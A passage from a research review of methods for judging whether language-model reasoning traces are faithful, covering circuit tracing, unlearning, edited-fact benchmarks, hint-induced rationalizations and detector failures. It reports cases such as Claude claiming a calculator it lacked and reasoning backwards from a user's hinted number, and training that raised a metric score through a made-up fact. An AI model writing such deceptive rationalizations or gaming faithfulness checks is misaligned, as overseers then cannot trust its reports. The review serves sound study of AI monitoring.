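They are more cautious about negative results. An unchanged answer may mean that the trace was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another valid way to reach the answer. They therefore call their rate a lower bound on faithfulness. It is a lower bound only if every change in the answer came from losing information the model had used.

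The method applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, because the model must answer the final question without one. This excludes cases where writing out the reasoning changed the answer. When *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied the method to hints, it was likewise limited to cases where the model chose the hinted option without writing anything. If the method changes the answer, this shows that the answer without a trace depended on the same information as the sentence, but not that the model used the sentence when it wrote the trace. Like deletion, the method measures importance, but of information in the weights.

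To compare these scores with plausibility, Tutek and colleagues showed people 100 steps in context and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well each supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the unlearning score, which rose to 0.27 when the researchers left out steps whose removal had made the answer more likely. These results fit the abstract's statement that important steps do not align well with what people find plausible. The paper's conclusion that people don't consider highly relevant steps plausible is too strong, because a weak positive correlation means that the two ratings have little relation to each other, not that people find important steps implausible.

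This is compatible with the positive correlation that Yeo and colleagues found, because they compared averages for whole models, whereas Tutek and colleagues compared individual steps. A better model can have higher averages on both measures even if readers can't tell which of its steps matter.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to reconstruct the model's computation. Individual units in a language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues therefore train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original using "features", which are active less often than the units and easier to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5.

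The method draws a graph of which features influenced which others in producing a single word of output. The researchers remove weak connections and group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

Claude explained 36 + 59 by the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but the graph shows two internal paths that work differently. One adds roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, turning the final digits 6 and 9 into a sum ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, separately from learning to add.

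The table entry for 6 and 9 has the same role in other contexts. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume would have appeared in 1960, it helped the model predict the year 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers swapped it for the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. This result is good evidence that they had correctly identified what the entry does.

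Circuit tracing also helped explain an actual chain of thought. Claude was asked to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. In its chain of thought, Claude gave the cosine as 0.8. The graph shows that it took the 4 from the user's message and divided it by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's number, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new number. When asked about the square root of 0.64, however, Claude always calculated the square root of 64 correctly, whichever answer the researchers had the user suggest.

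Changing the hint would have been enough to show that the answer depended on it. The graph also shows how the model produced a particular false step. This is close to a ground-truth label because it is based on evidence of how the step arose rather than on the text of the trace. However, the label covers only one step, and the researchers already suspected what they would find.

Labels based on a failure to find evidence are weaker. When the cosine question came without a suggested answer, the researchers found no sign of a real calculation but couldn't rule one out. Claude's claim in that trace that it used a calculator is false regardless of what the graph shows, because it didn't have one. The method also doesn't explain what determines which earlier words the model attends to, so Lindsey and colleagues couldn't say why Claude used the user's number.

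Even a good graph may not support a simple label of "faithful" or "unfaithful". When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changes the answer to Sacramento. But the Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin". A trace that says "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would describe a computation that took place but omit the direct connection. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they studied, so circuit tracing would often lead to the label "partly faithful".

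### Can the test change the mechanism?

Most of these methods disturb the model and use its response to infer what it was doing before. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, argues that the disturbance can change the mechanism being studied.

They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, 256 sums of two three-digit numbers, with traces in a fixed format. The trace for 111 + 435 includes this passage:

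> 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641, as it should if it relied on that number. It did so in only 21.1% of cases, and in 9.4% when they changed only the first 511. When they changed both, it did so every time. Testing either number alone would have suggested that the model rarely used it.

The researchers suspected that the model detected the inconsistency and stopped relying on the altered number. To test this, they recorded the model's attention patterns on other sums and imposed them on the runs with the altered number. An attention pattern determines how much information each word receives from earlier words.

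| Attention pattern | Model continues from the altered number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from other runs with an altered number | 14.7% |
| Copied from runs without alterations | 73.3% |

Copying a pattern didn't raise the rate by itself, as the middle row shows; the pattern had to come from undisturbed runs. Another experiment altered the internal state for the number at different layers instead of changing the text. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was in the middle layers, and mostly kept its original answer when the change was earlier or later. Kang and colleagues infer that the model detects a problem in its early layers and then takes its information from somewhere else.

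This is strong evidence that the edit changed how the model handled that step. It is unclear how far the result extends, because the attention experiment tested one model on easy sums, at a step where the effect was among the clearest. The traces came from a template, so the model was continuing text it hadn't written. The experiment also imposed attention patterns on the model, so 73.3% isn't necessarily how often the model relies on the number in an ordinary run.

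Kang and colleagues also conclude that the model had sometimes settled on its answer independently of the trace. When they changed the 546 at the end of the calculation, the model still gave the original sum in the next sentence about half the time. But 541 + 5 was still in the text, so the model could have repeated the addition.

Errors can also occur in the other direction. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which patching activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which makes an unimportant state look important. In other studies, other parts of the model took over when researchers disabled the usual mechanism, which makes an important part look unnecessary. Activation patching and unlearning are both prone to these errors. Circuit tracing is somewhat less prone to them because it builds its graph from an undisturbed run and uses interventions only as a check, but it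 relies more heavily on the replacement model.

### Cost, access and long traces

All of these methods have so far worked mainly with short texts.

| Method | Access needed | Work for one example | Text studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Output probabilities | About 4 minutes of computing | Short traces and explanations after the answer |
| Causal Faithfulness | Reading and overwriting internal states | One run for each token and layer | Explanations after the answer |
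| Unlearning | Changing the weights | Five updates for each step, then a new answer | Traces of about six to nine sentences |
| Circuit tracing | Internal states and a trained replacement model | One graph for each output token, usually with interpretation by hand | Mostly short prompts and single steps |

An outside auditor of a commercial model usually has none of this access. Parcalabescu and Frank note that companies often withhold even the output probabilities that CC-SHAP needs. Developers can run all four methods on their own models, and outsiders can run them on open-weight models. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, used a public set of about 2.5 million features for Gemma-2-2B.

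The computation required grows quickly with the length of the trace. Patching every state for a 50-token prompt in that model takes 1,300 runs. An 8,000-token trace would take 208,000 runs, each over a much longer text. Bogdan and colleagues studied traces of 144 sentences, and unlearning one of these sentence by sentence would require 144 altered copies of the model. Tutek and colleagues used short traces, but computation still limited them to checking for general damage on 10 traces for each model and question set.

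Circuit tracing also explains only one token per graph, so a long trace would need many graphs, and someone would have to work out how they fit together. Lindsey and colleagues report gaining satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published cases are a biased sample of successes. Success on a quarter of short prompts gives little reason to expect a complete account of a trace with hundreds of steps.

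*ADAG* (2026) groups the parts of a graph and describes them without human help, which could reduce the manual work. It was developed partly on the question about Dallas, for which researchers had already found a similar two-step mechanism in Claude and in Llama 3.1 8B. The question is therefore a good test of whether the software can recover a known result, but it is much easier than an unfamiliar trace.

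For now, a developer could use circuit tracing only on selected steps of a trace, such as a suspicious number in a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could serve as an automatic classifier. Such a classifier would need reliable labels, and the few that circuit tracing has produced come from cases where the researchers had a clear guess about what the model was doing.

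## Tests that construct the ground truth

Circuit tracing can reveal how a model produced one line of a reasoning trace, but each case takes a long investigation. Researchers can avoid that work by arranging in advance how the model will reach an answer. They can train a model to rely on a particular word, feed it a false fact or tell it the answer, and then see whether a faithfulness metric detects the difference. The labels are reliable only if the arrangement worked, so researchers have to check that the model did what they intended.

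### Random highlights and planted shortcuts

In 2022, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity to compare faithfulness metrics for feature attributions. Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which a metric scores the more faithful explanation higher. They paired real attributions with random ones.

Random scores occasionally highlight the right words by chance, so a few pairs will be labeled in the wrong order. If a share ε of the pairs is mislabeled, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε, because each mislabeled pair changes the count by at most one. Chan and colleagues prove an error bound of this kind.

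Some metrics often fail to score an attribution method's highlights above random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a test that deletes the highlighted words and 0.349 for one that keeps only those words. Versions that account for each word's importance reached 0.529 and 0.462. Guessing would give 0.5 without ties, but the original definition of diagnosticity gives no credit for a tie, so ties may explain part of the shortfall. The scores also varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

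*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes how to control what a model relies on. Suppose researchers want a film-review classifier to rely on the made-up word "zorb". They copy some reviews, insert the word and label every copy negative, whatever the review says. They train one model on the original reviews and another of the same design on the originals and the altered copies together. Both models should do about equally well on ordinary reviews, but the second should also call nearly every review with "zorb" negative. If half of those reviews were originally positive, a model that ignored the word would call only about half of them negative. An attribution method passes if it ranks "zorb" first in these reviews.

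The accuracy check makes this label credible because it tests the trained model, not just the rule behind the data. It doesn't rule out some influence from the other words. The method also establishes only which input mattered, whereas a chain of thought contains claims about a series of steps.

### Two models with different reasons for the same answer

A test of written explanations can't use random text the way a test of highlights uses random highlights, because random text is obviously not an explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) instead change which facts a model treats as true. They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. The same researchers later argued that a trace can be faithful without naming a hint.

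In their main example, the question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One model is edited to contain the false fact that she is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. The explanation "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. The same explanation with "lawyer" is also false about the real Rihanna and reads equally well, so a judge who sees only the text can't do better than guess which one is faithful.

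To score a metric *F*, the experimenters take one edited model and *n* questions. For each question they have an explanation *e* that fits this model's edit and an explanation *e*′ that fits the other model's edit. They compute

D(*F*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *d*(*e*, *e*′)

where *d* is 1 if *F* scores *e* higher than *e*′, 0.5 if the scores are equal, and 0 if *F* scores *e* lower.

The half point for ties matters a great deal for metrics that give only a yes or a no. Suppose such a metric scores both explanations the same in 96 of 100 pairs and ranks three of the other four correctly. Its diagnosticity is (3 + 48)/100 = 0.51. If ties counted as failures, it would be 0.03, and the metric would seem to favor the unfaithful explanation. But with the half point, a score near 0.5 can come either from a metric that ranks pairs at random or from one that hardly ever separates the two explanations.

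The framework can test only metrics that accept explanations written by someone else and score each one separately. This rules out counterfactual tests that change the question and collect a new explanation, and Siegel and colleagues' correlation across a whole dataset.

### Four tasks, seven scores

Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks of increasing difficulty. In each one, a false fact changes the reason for the answer but should not change the answer.

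| Task | Example question | Shared answer | Reasons in the two explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | No | She is a researcher; she is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to Tonga or France? | France | Both cities are capitals; both are just cities in those countries |
| Object Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | 2 | Apple and grape; dog and grape |
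| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | No | Baldwin has 3; Baldwin has 4 |

The Analogy and Object Counting tasks have 1,000 questions each. The Multi-hop task has 200, with false facts and explanations that GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand.

Zaman and Srivastava tested the four editing tests by Lanham and colleagues, Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP, and simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps a second, smaller model predict the answer. Most of the editing tests originally gave a yes or a no, so they turned them into scores by measuring how much the model's confidence in its answer falls after the edit. A larger fall counts as more faithful, except for paraphrasing, where it counts as less faithful. "Filler tokens" here means the newer kind of test, which checks whether confidence falls when dots replace the explanation.

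These are the published diagnosticity scores, with Gemma-2-9B first and Qwen2.5-7B second:

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation before the answer* | | | | |
| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
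| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |

For explanations before the answer, the filler tokens metric won 29 of its 32 comparisons with the other metrics, and all three losses were on Analogy. Zaman and Srivastava write that no other metric reliably beat 0.5 on the Multi-hop task, but this can't apply to explanations after the answer, where CC-SHAP scored 0.658 for Gemma, more than four standard errors above 0.5 on 200 questions.

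Simulatability stayed close to 0.5, and on FactCheck it could not have moved far from that value. The smaller model predicts "no" whether its input states that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer, because it has no information about which false fact the tested model received.

The yes-or-no versions of the editing tests also mostly stayed near 0.5. On FactCheck with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.500 in its yes-or-no version and 0.828 when it measured the change in confidence. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are generally more diagnostic. The exception was paraphrasing, whose yes-or-no version did better on three of the four tasks, although they describe such differences as small and mostly not significant. They add that it matters a lot whether the score keeps the direction of the change in confidence. Theirs does, unlike the step-removal score in FaithCoT-Bench,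 because a model that becomes more confident without its explanation gives no sign of having relied on it.

### Did the edits take hold?

In the main experiments, the two "edited models" are one model with two different prompts, each containing the new facts and an instruction to use them. Zaman and Srivastava chose this method because it can express more complicated edits than changing the weights can, and because earlier research found that it works better for multi-step reasoning.

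They checked the edits by measuring how well the model predicted each explanation. If the edit made the model treat Rihanna as a researcher, the model should predict the explanation that calls her a researcher better than the one that calls her a lawyer. This was true of nearly all pairs on FactCheck. But the word "researcher" appears in the prompt, and language models predict repeated words easily. The check therefore shows that the fact affected how well the model predicted the explanation, but not that the model used the fact to answer the question.

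On Analogy, the intended explanation was the less surprising one in fewer than half of the pairs. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the false capitals conflicted with facts the models had learned well, and they call the results from prompt edits on this task unreliable. The highest score in the table, CC-SHAP's 0.939, is also on Analogy.

The design of the Analogy task could also explain the extreme scores. In the other tasks, either explanation can be the faithful one, depending on which edited model the experimenters test. In Analogy they have to test the model with the false capitals, because Paris is a city in France for both models. The faithful explanation is therefore always like "Paris is a city in France" and the unfaithful one is always like "The capital of France is Paris". A metric that merely scores one of these wordings higher will get close to 1 or 0. That could be why CC-SHAP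 scored 0.939 with Gemma and 0.318 with Qwen. The difference in wording also complicates the check on the edits, since the sentence about capitals may simply be more predictable.

Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a method that writes new facts into the model's weights. By their measure, these edits were much more reliable than the prompt edits on Analogy and Object Counting but much less reliable on FactCheck. Filler tokens scored 0.768 on Analogy but 0.496 on Object Counting, down from 0.630 with prompt edits. CC-SHAP, applied to explanations before the answer, had the highest score on Analogy with prompt edits but scored 0.246 with MEMIT, despite the more reliable edits. The fixed wording could again be responsible for the low score.

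They report that the editing method made no significant difference except on FactCheck, and conclude that it doesn't matter much for the overall results. That inference seems too generous, because the leading metric drops to chance on a task where the edits had improved.

### Explanations the model didn't write

Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations themselves, using templates or GPT-4o, because a model's own explanation may leave out the edited fact. This also weakens the labels, which depend on the answer coming from the edit and not from the explanation. For the metrics that treat the explanation as a chain of thought, the model reads it before answering, so the explanation can affect the answer. Suppose the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher and the supplied explanation says that she is a lawyer and not a singer. If the model answers "no" because it has read that she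 is not a singer, the explanation labeled "unfaithful" helped produce the answer.

They also ran the test on Qwen with explanations that the model wrote itself:

| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens, supplied explanations | 0.828 | 0.561 | 0.630 | 0.682 |
| Filler tokens, Qwen's own explanations | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.528 | 0.507 |
| Paraphrasing, supplied explanations | 0.556 | 0.535 | 0.425 | 0.448 |
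| Paraphrasing, Qwen's own explanations | 0.596 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.670 |

The filler-tokens metric lost nearly all of its advantage, and paraphrasing became the best metric. The researchers found no significant overall difference between the two kinds of explanation. They also noticed that Qwen's own explanations often failed to reflect the edits on Analogy and Object Counting, so the labels for those tasks are doubtful. They don't describe this problem on FactCheck, where the fall was steepest. Only the results with Qwen's own explanations resemble a real audit, in which the model writes the trace.

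### Why replacing the explanation with dots did so well

The score for filler tokens is the model's confidence after reading the explanation minus its confidence after reading dots. Suppose that the prompt says Rihanna is a researcher, and take some invented numbers:

| Explanation | Confidence in "no" with explanation | Confidence in "no" with dots | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a researcher | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
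| She is a lawyer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The metric ranks the pair correctly, but the dots are the same in both rows, so they don't affect the ranking. Comparing the model's confidence after each explanation would give the same result, and an explanation that contradicts the prompt will often leave the model less confident. In the standard version of the test, each character becomes three dots, so the two runs differ slightly in length. In a variant that replaces the whole explanation with a single "...", the dots have no effect on the ranking if both explanations lead to the same answer. That variant did better on every task except Object Counting, where it made little difference.

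Paraphrasing uses the same fall in confidence but scores it in the opposite direction. If confidence before the edit drives both metrics, one should do badly where the other does well. This roughly held on Object Counting in a further experiment with larger Qwen models. Filler tokens scored 0.942 on the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.903 on the 72-billion-parameter model, while paraphrasing scored 0.117 and 0.137. The pattern was much less regular on the other tasks, so confidence before the edit can't be the whole explanation.

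The same experiment suggests that a ranking is unlikely to hold across models. On Analogy, the filler-tokens score fell from 0.934 to 0.358 to 0.218 as model size increased. (The appendix text places this decline on Object Counting, but the appendix table shows an increase there.) The researchers checked the edits and found that they became more reliable with model size, so poor edits are unlikely to have caused the decline.

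Comparing two explanations of the same answer is also easier than an audit, because the model's ability to answer without any explanation cancels out of the comparison. An auditor has one trace per question and has to compare it with traces for other questions, some of which the model could answer unaided. A score based on lost confidence can then rank honest solutions of easy problems below rationalizations, as step removal did when compared with the human labels.

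### Instructed rationalizations

Angdembay and colleagues constructed traces of that more realistic kind, to be judged one at a time. They wanted many more unfaithful examples than the 340 in FaithCoT-Bench and built them in two ways.

In the simpler construction, researchers give a model a maths problem under two conditions. In the first, the model solves the problem step by step, and the researchers keep the trace if the answer is right. In the second, they tell the model the right answer and ask for "clear, convincing step-by-step reasoning" that leads to it. Both traces end in the same correct answer. The researchers then remove the instruction and train probes on the model's hidden states to separate the solutions from the rationalizations.

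The probes scored above chance in all seven open models, with AUROC on held-out problems ranging from 0.56 for a small reasoning model to 0.81 for Qwen-2.5-7B. A classifier that used only stylistic features stayed near chance for five of the models but reached 0.64 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.67 for Gemma-4-12B, so part of the difference between the classes in those two models was stylistic.

The researchers know that the model had the answer before it started writing, but not whether it also solved the problem. A model that has to justify 45 as the sum of 17 and 28 may add the numbers and write down what it does, in which case its trace would be faithful. This risk is greatest on easy problems, and half of the source material comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems.

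The researchers also assume that a trace is "genuine" if the model got the right answer without help. But Arcuschin and colleagues found invented justifications for correct answers to competition problems, and a model may also reproduce an answer from its training data.

### Hint-induced answer changes

The other construction starts with problems that a model got wrong. The researchers ask the model again and add, "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B is the right answer. They keep the trace if the model answers B and never refers to the hint. For comparison, they use problems that the model solved without a hint. In one example, Llama first answered E to an algebra problem, then produced a coherent derivation of B after the hint.

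Every trace in this set ends in a right answer, so a metric can't succeed by detecting errors. On the algebra and grade-school test sets, the procedure gave 185 hint-induced and 428 genuine traces for Llama, and 70 and 464 for Qwen.

They could compute the step-removal score only for the multiple-choice algebra problems:

| Hint | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A user's tentative suggestion | 0.389 (0.301 to 0.481) | 0.251 (0.166 to 0.350) |
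| A note that the answer key lists the answer | 0.390 | 0.270 |

These are AUROCs with the score used as intended, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. With Qwen, step removal ranked about three quarters of the pairs in the wrong order.

The labels behind these figures are less reliable than they look. The models sampled their answers at random, so a wrong answer on one attempt doesn't mean that the model couldn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked once more without a hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems in its hint-induced set, so many traces labeled "hint-induced" may be ordinary solutions that succeeded on the second attempt. When given two further attempts, Llama failed both times on only 25% of its problems, and Qwen on 29%.

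Angdembay and colleagues claim only that the sampled answer changed when the hint was present and that the trace didn't mention the hint. They call it an inference that the model started from the answer and worked backwards.

The two groups also come from different questions, and these differ in difficulty. The model solved all the problems behind the genuine traces on the first attempt and failed all the others. A probe given only the question could separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.65 in both models. Step removal would probably give higher scores on the harder problems even if every trace were faithful, so the inversion is weak evidence about how the metric scores rationalizations.

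Probes that read the whole trace did better, at 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. A classifier that used the traces' text reached 0.611 and 0.751. The probes beat the best of these simpler methods by only 0.08 to 0.11, so much of what they detected was available without looking inside the model.

### Do constructed traces resemble the ones people label?

Angdembay and colleagues then took the probes that they had trained on constructed traces and tested them on the human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. If the two kinds of unfaithfulness have something in common inside the model, such a probe should do better than chance. The table gives the average AUROC across all layers:

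| Probe trained on | Human-labelled traces with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-induced traces | Wrong answers | 0.616 (p = 0.017) | 0.484 (p = 0.74) |
| Hint-induced traces | Right answers | 0.555 (p = 0.11) | 0.425 (p = 0.93) |
| Instructed traces | Wrong answers | 0.431 (not significant) | – |
| Instructed traces | Right answers | 0.557 (p = 0.12) | 0.517 (p = 0.37) |

The only significant result is for Llama's hint-induced traces, and it remains significant after correction for the two tests the researchers had planned. Difficulty is unlikely to explain it, because a probe trained on the questions alone scored 0.413 on the same labels. A text classifier scored 0.476. When the researchers used only the problems that Llama failed repeatedly, the average was similar (0.596), but with 47 traces it was no longer significant (p = 0.078).

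In an exploratory test with hint-induced traces from LogiQA, the earlier result reversed, and Qwen's probes transferred weakly (0.553, p = 0.046) while Llama's did not. Oddly, the hint-induced traces all had right answers but matched the human labels on wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest, as one candidate explanation, that in both cases the displayed reasoning may not have produced the answer, but they say the shared factor remains unidentified.

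Instructed rationalizations were significantly detectable in every model the researchers tried, but probes trained on them did not predict the human labels. The researchers therefore warn that a detector that does well when trained or tested on instructed traces may have learned to recognise the effects of the instruction.

Their stronger conclusion, that the instructed traces are a poor substitute for natural unfaithfulness, depends on the human labels being right. The annotators looked for gaps, reversals and weak arguments, but the instruction asked for a convincing derivation, so they would probably have labelled many of the instructed traces faithful. A probe that had learned to detect convincing rationalizations would therefore find few among the traces that people labelled unfaithful. The failure to transfer may reflect a flaw in the instructed traces, the human labels or both.

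### Traces of a known algorithm

Researchers could also have a model write out the steps of an algorithm, which a program can check line by line. For example, they could train a small model on thousands of column additions that a program had produced. The program could then verify every carry in the model's traces. A trace that passes is valid, meaning each line follows the algorithm's rules.

Checking whether the written steps are valid does not test whether they are faithful to the model's computation. A checker that applies only the rules of addition would accept a column addition printed by a model that had recalled the answer, and it would reject an accurate record from a model that had computed 7 + 8 as 16.

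A network trained on traces from a known algorithm can learn to reproduce the text without carrying out the steps, so researchers would still need evidence that its answer depends on the quantities in the trace. They could look for a stored quantity inside the model, such as a carry in arithmetic, and change it to see whether the answer changes. They could also build the model by hand so that they know its mechanism. Algorithmic traces help because every line has a definite meaning, so researchers know exactly which internal quantity to look for.

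### What each construction establishes

| Construction | What the researchers know | What the label assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | The highlights were drawn without reference to the model | The real attribution is more faithful than the random one |
| Planted shortcut | The trained model follows the shortcut word on test examples | Other words had little influence |
| Edited facts | The two versions of the model received different facts | The edit took hold, and the answer came from it and not from the supplied explanation |
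| Instructed rationalization | The model had the answer before it wrote the trace | The model didn't also solve the problem, and the comparison traces are faithful |
| Hint-induced change | The answer was wrong without the hint and right with it, and the trace omits the hint | The hint caused the change, the model worked backwards from it, and the comparison traces are faithful |
| Algorithmic trace | Each line does or doesn't follow the algorithm | The model carries out the steps that it writes |

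## How proxy scores give false reassurance

People usually run a faithfulness detector to learn which traces to trust. Suppose a company has 1,000 traces, 260 of them unfaithful, which is about the share in the public release of FaithCoT-Bench. It screens all 1,000 with a detector and relies on the ones that pass.

| How often the detector is right, on faithful and unfaithful traces alike | Traces that pass | Unfaithful traces among them |
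|---|---|---|
| 70% | 596 | 78 (13%) |
| 50%, by guessing | 500 | 130 (26%) |
| 35%, because its score is inverted | 428 | 169 (39%) |

The first detector halves the share of unfaithful traces, the second leaves it unchanged, and the third is worse than no screening. These operating points are illustrative. Step removal had an AUROC of about 0.35 against the human labels, meaning it ranked about 35% of pairs correctly, but an AUROC doesn't determine how often a detector is right at a particular cut-off.

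With no detector, the company could expect 74% of its traces to be faithful. If it has the third detector but believes it has the first, it expects 87% of the passing traces to be faithful when the actual figure is 61%. It is then about 13 percentage points more confident than it would be with no detector, even though the traces it relies on are about 13 points less likely to be faithful.

For other base rates, let *b* be the share of unfaithful traces and *s* the share that the detector gets right in each class. The share of unfaithful traces among those that pass is

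(1 − *s*)*b* / [(1 − *s*)*b* + *s*(1 − *b*)]

If only 5% of traces are unfaithful, about 2% of the traces that pass the first detector are unfaithful, compared with about 9% for the inverted one. Most passing traces are faithful with either detector, so the company is unlikely to notice the fault by chance.

Checking a sample of the flagged traces could reveal that the detector is inverted. In the original example, it flags 572 traces, of which 91 (16%) are unfaithful, a lower share than in a random sample. But the checkers would need to know how the model reached its answers. If they only read the text, they would accept the same convincing rationalizations that the detector had passed.

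A detector that is right 70% of the time can also be useless to a company that has already checked which answers are right, because the detector may just be recognising wrong answers. In the FaithCoT-Bench release, only 14% of the traces with right answers are unfaithful, so a detector that recognised wrong answers and nothing else would do nearly as well as the first one in the table.

### Training a model to score higher

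A developer might also use a metric as a training target. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* tested how training a model to score higher on one metric affects its scores on others. If the metrics measure the same property and the model really improves on it, the other scores should usually rise too.

The method, called FaithMATE, samples 40 traces for each question and scores them with one metric. It takes the highest-scoring trace as a good example and the lowest-scoring one as a bad example, then trains the model either to imitate the good examples or to prefer them to the bad ones. The experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

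The six metrics were four text-editing tests (early answering, adding mistakes, paraphrasing and filler tokens), CC-SHAP, and a version of the unlearning test. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so the researchers used it only for evaluation. Training on preferences raised the targeted score in 29 of 30 cases and imitation in 26 of 30. The other scores rose less reliably:

| Metric used in training | Metric used in evaluation | Cases that improved |
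|---|---|---|
| A text-editing test | Another text-editing test | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| A text-editing test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Text-editing tests and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

The first row combines 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA with 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If training had no effect on the other tests, about half the cases would have improved by chance. The clearest conflict was between adding mistakes and paraphrasing. When the researchers trained models on the adding-mistakes test, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on adding mistakes by changing its answer after an edit, and on paraphrasing by keeping it, so training on adding mistakes may have made the models too sensitive to harmless changes of wording.

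The researchers conclude that unlearning is the more dependable training target, but the counts offer little support for this. They left Llama trained by imitation on LogiQA out of the last row because its results were exceptionally poor. Their appendix shows that only one of that run's five other scores improved, by 0.0001. With the run included, the last row becomes 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the row above it. Unlearning also took about 20 minutes per trace, so scoring 40 traces for a single question would take over 13 hours on one processor.

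A trace's score can rise without the trace becoming more trustworthy. One question was about which of four wheels would stop a car quickest. Before training, Qwen's reasoning favored dry brake pads, but its final answer was the wheel with wet ones. After training, it again chose wet pads, this time with the reasoning that "water acts as a bonding agent". Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. Both answers were wrong, but the contradiction in the first trace would have warned a reader. The second trace had no such contradiction because its reasoning supported the wrong answer with a made-up fact.

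In another case, both before and after training, the model compared the same four options about plant growth and chose the same right answer. The two traces differ mainly in wording, but the adding-mistakes score rose from 0.01 to 0.99. All eight large gains that appeared only on this metric came from traces that were wordy before training, and on average the traces shrank from 899 to 730 characters. A developer who saw only the scores could mistake more concise writing for a change in how the model reasons.

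The largest gains came from merging the weights of a Llama model trained on early answering with those of one trained on filler tokens. On OpenBookQA, the merged model's early-answering score was 0.38, compared with 0.12 for the original model and 0.15 to 0.17 for the two trained ones, but its paraphrasing score moved further from the target of zero. The study had no ground-truth labels, so these results don't show whether the models became more or less faithful. However, a developer could report a large improvement like this on one metric while another got worse.

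### Stress-testing the detectors

A detector that works on the data used to develop it may still fail on other traces. Mohammad and colleagues tested six detectors for this, including their own, SIFT, which uses a model's internal states. They collected 14,996 traces and measured each detector's AUROC on subjects, models and a language (Turkish) that it had not been trained on.

| What the detector uses | Familiar data | Other subjects | Other models | Other language |
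|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a planted cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Final-layer hidden states | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Behavioural and internal features together | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

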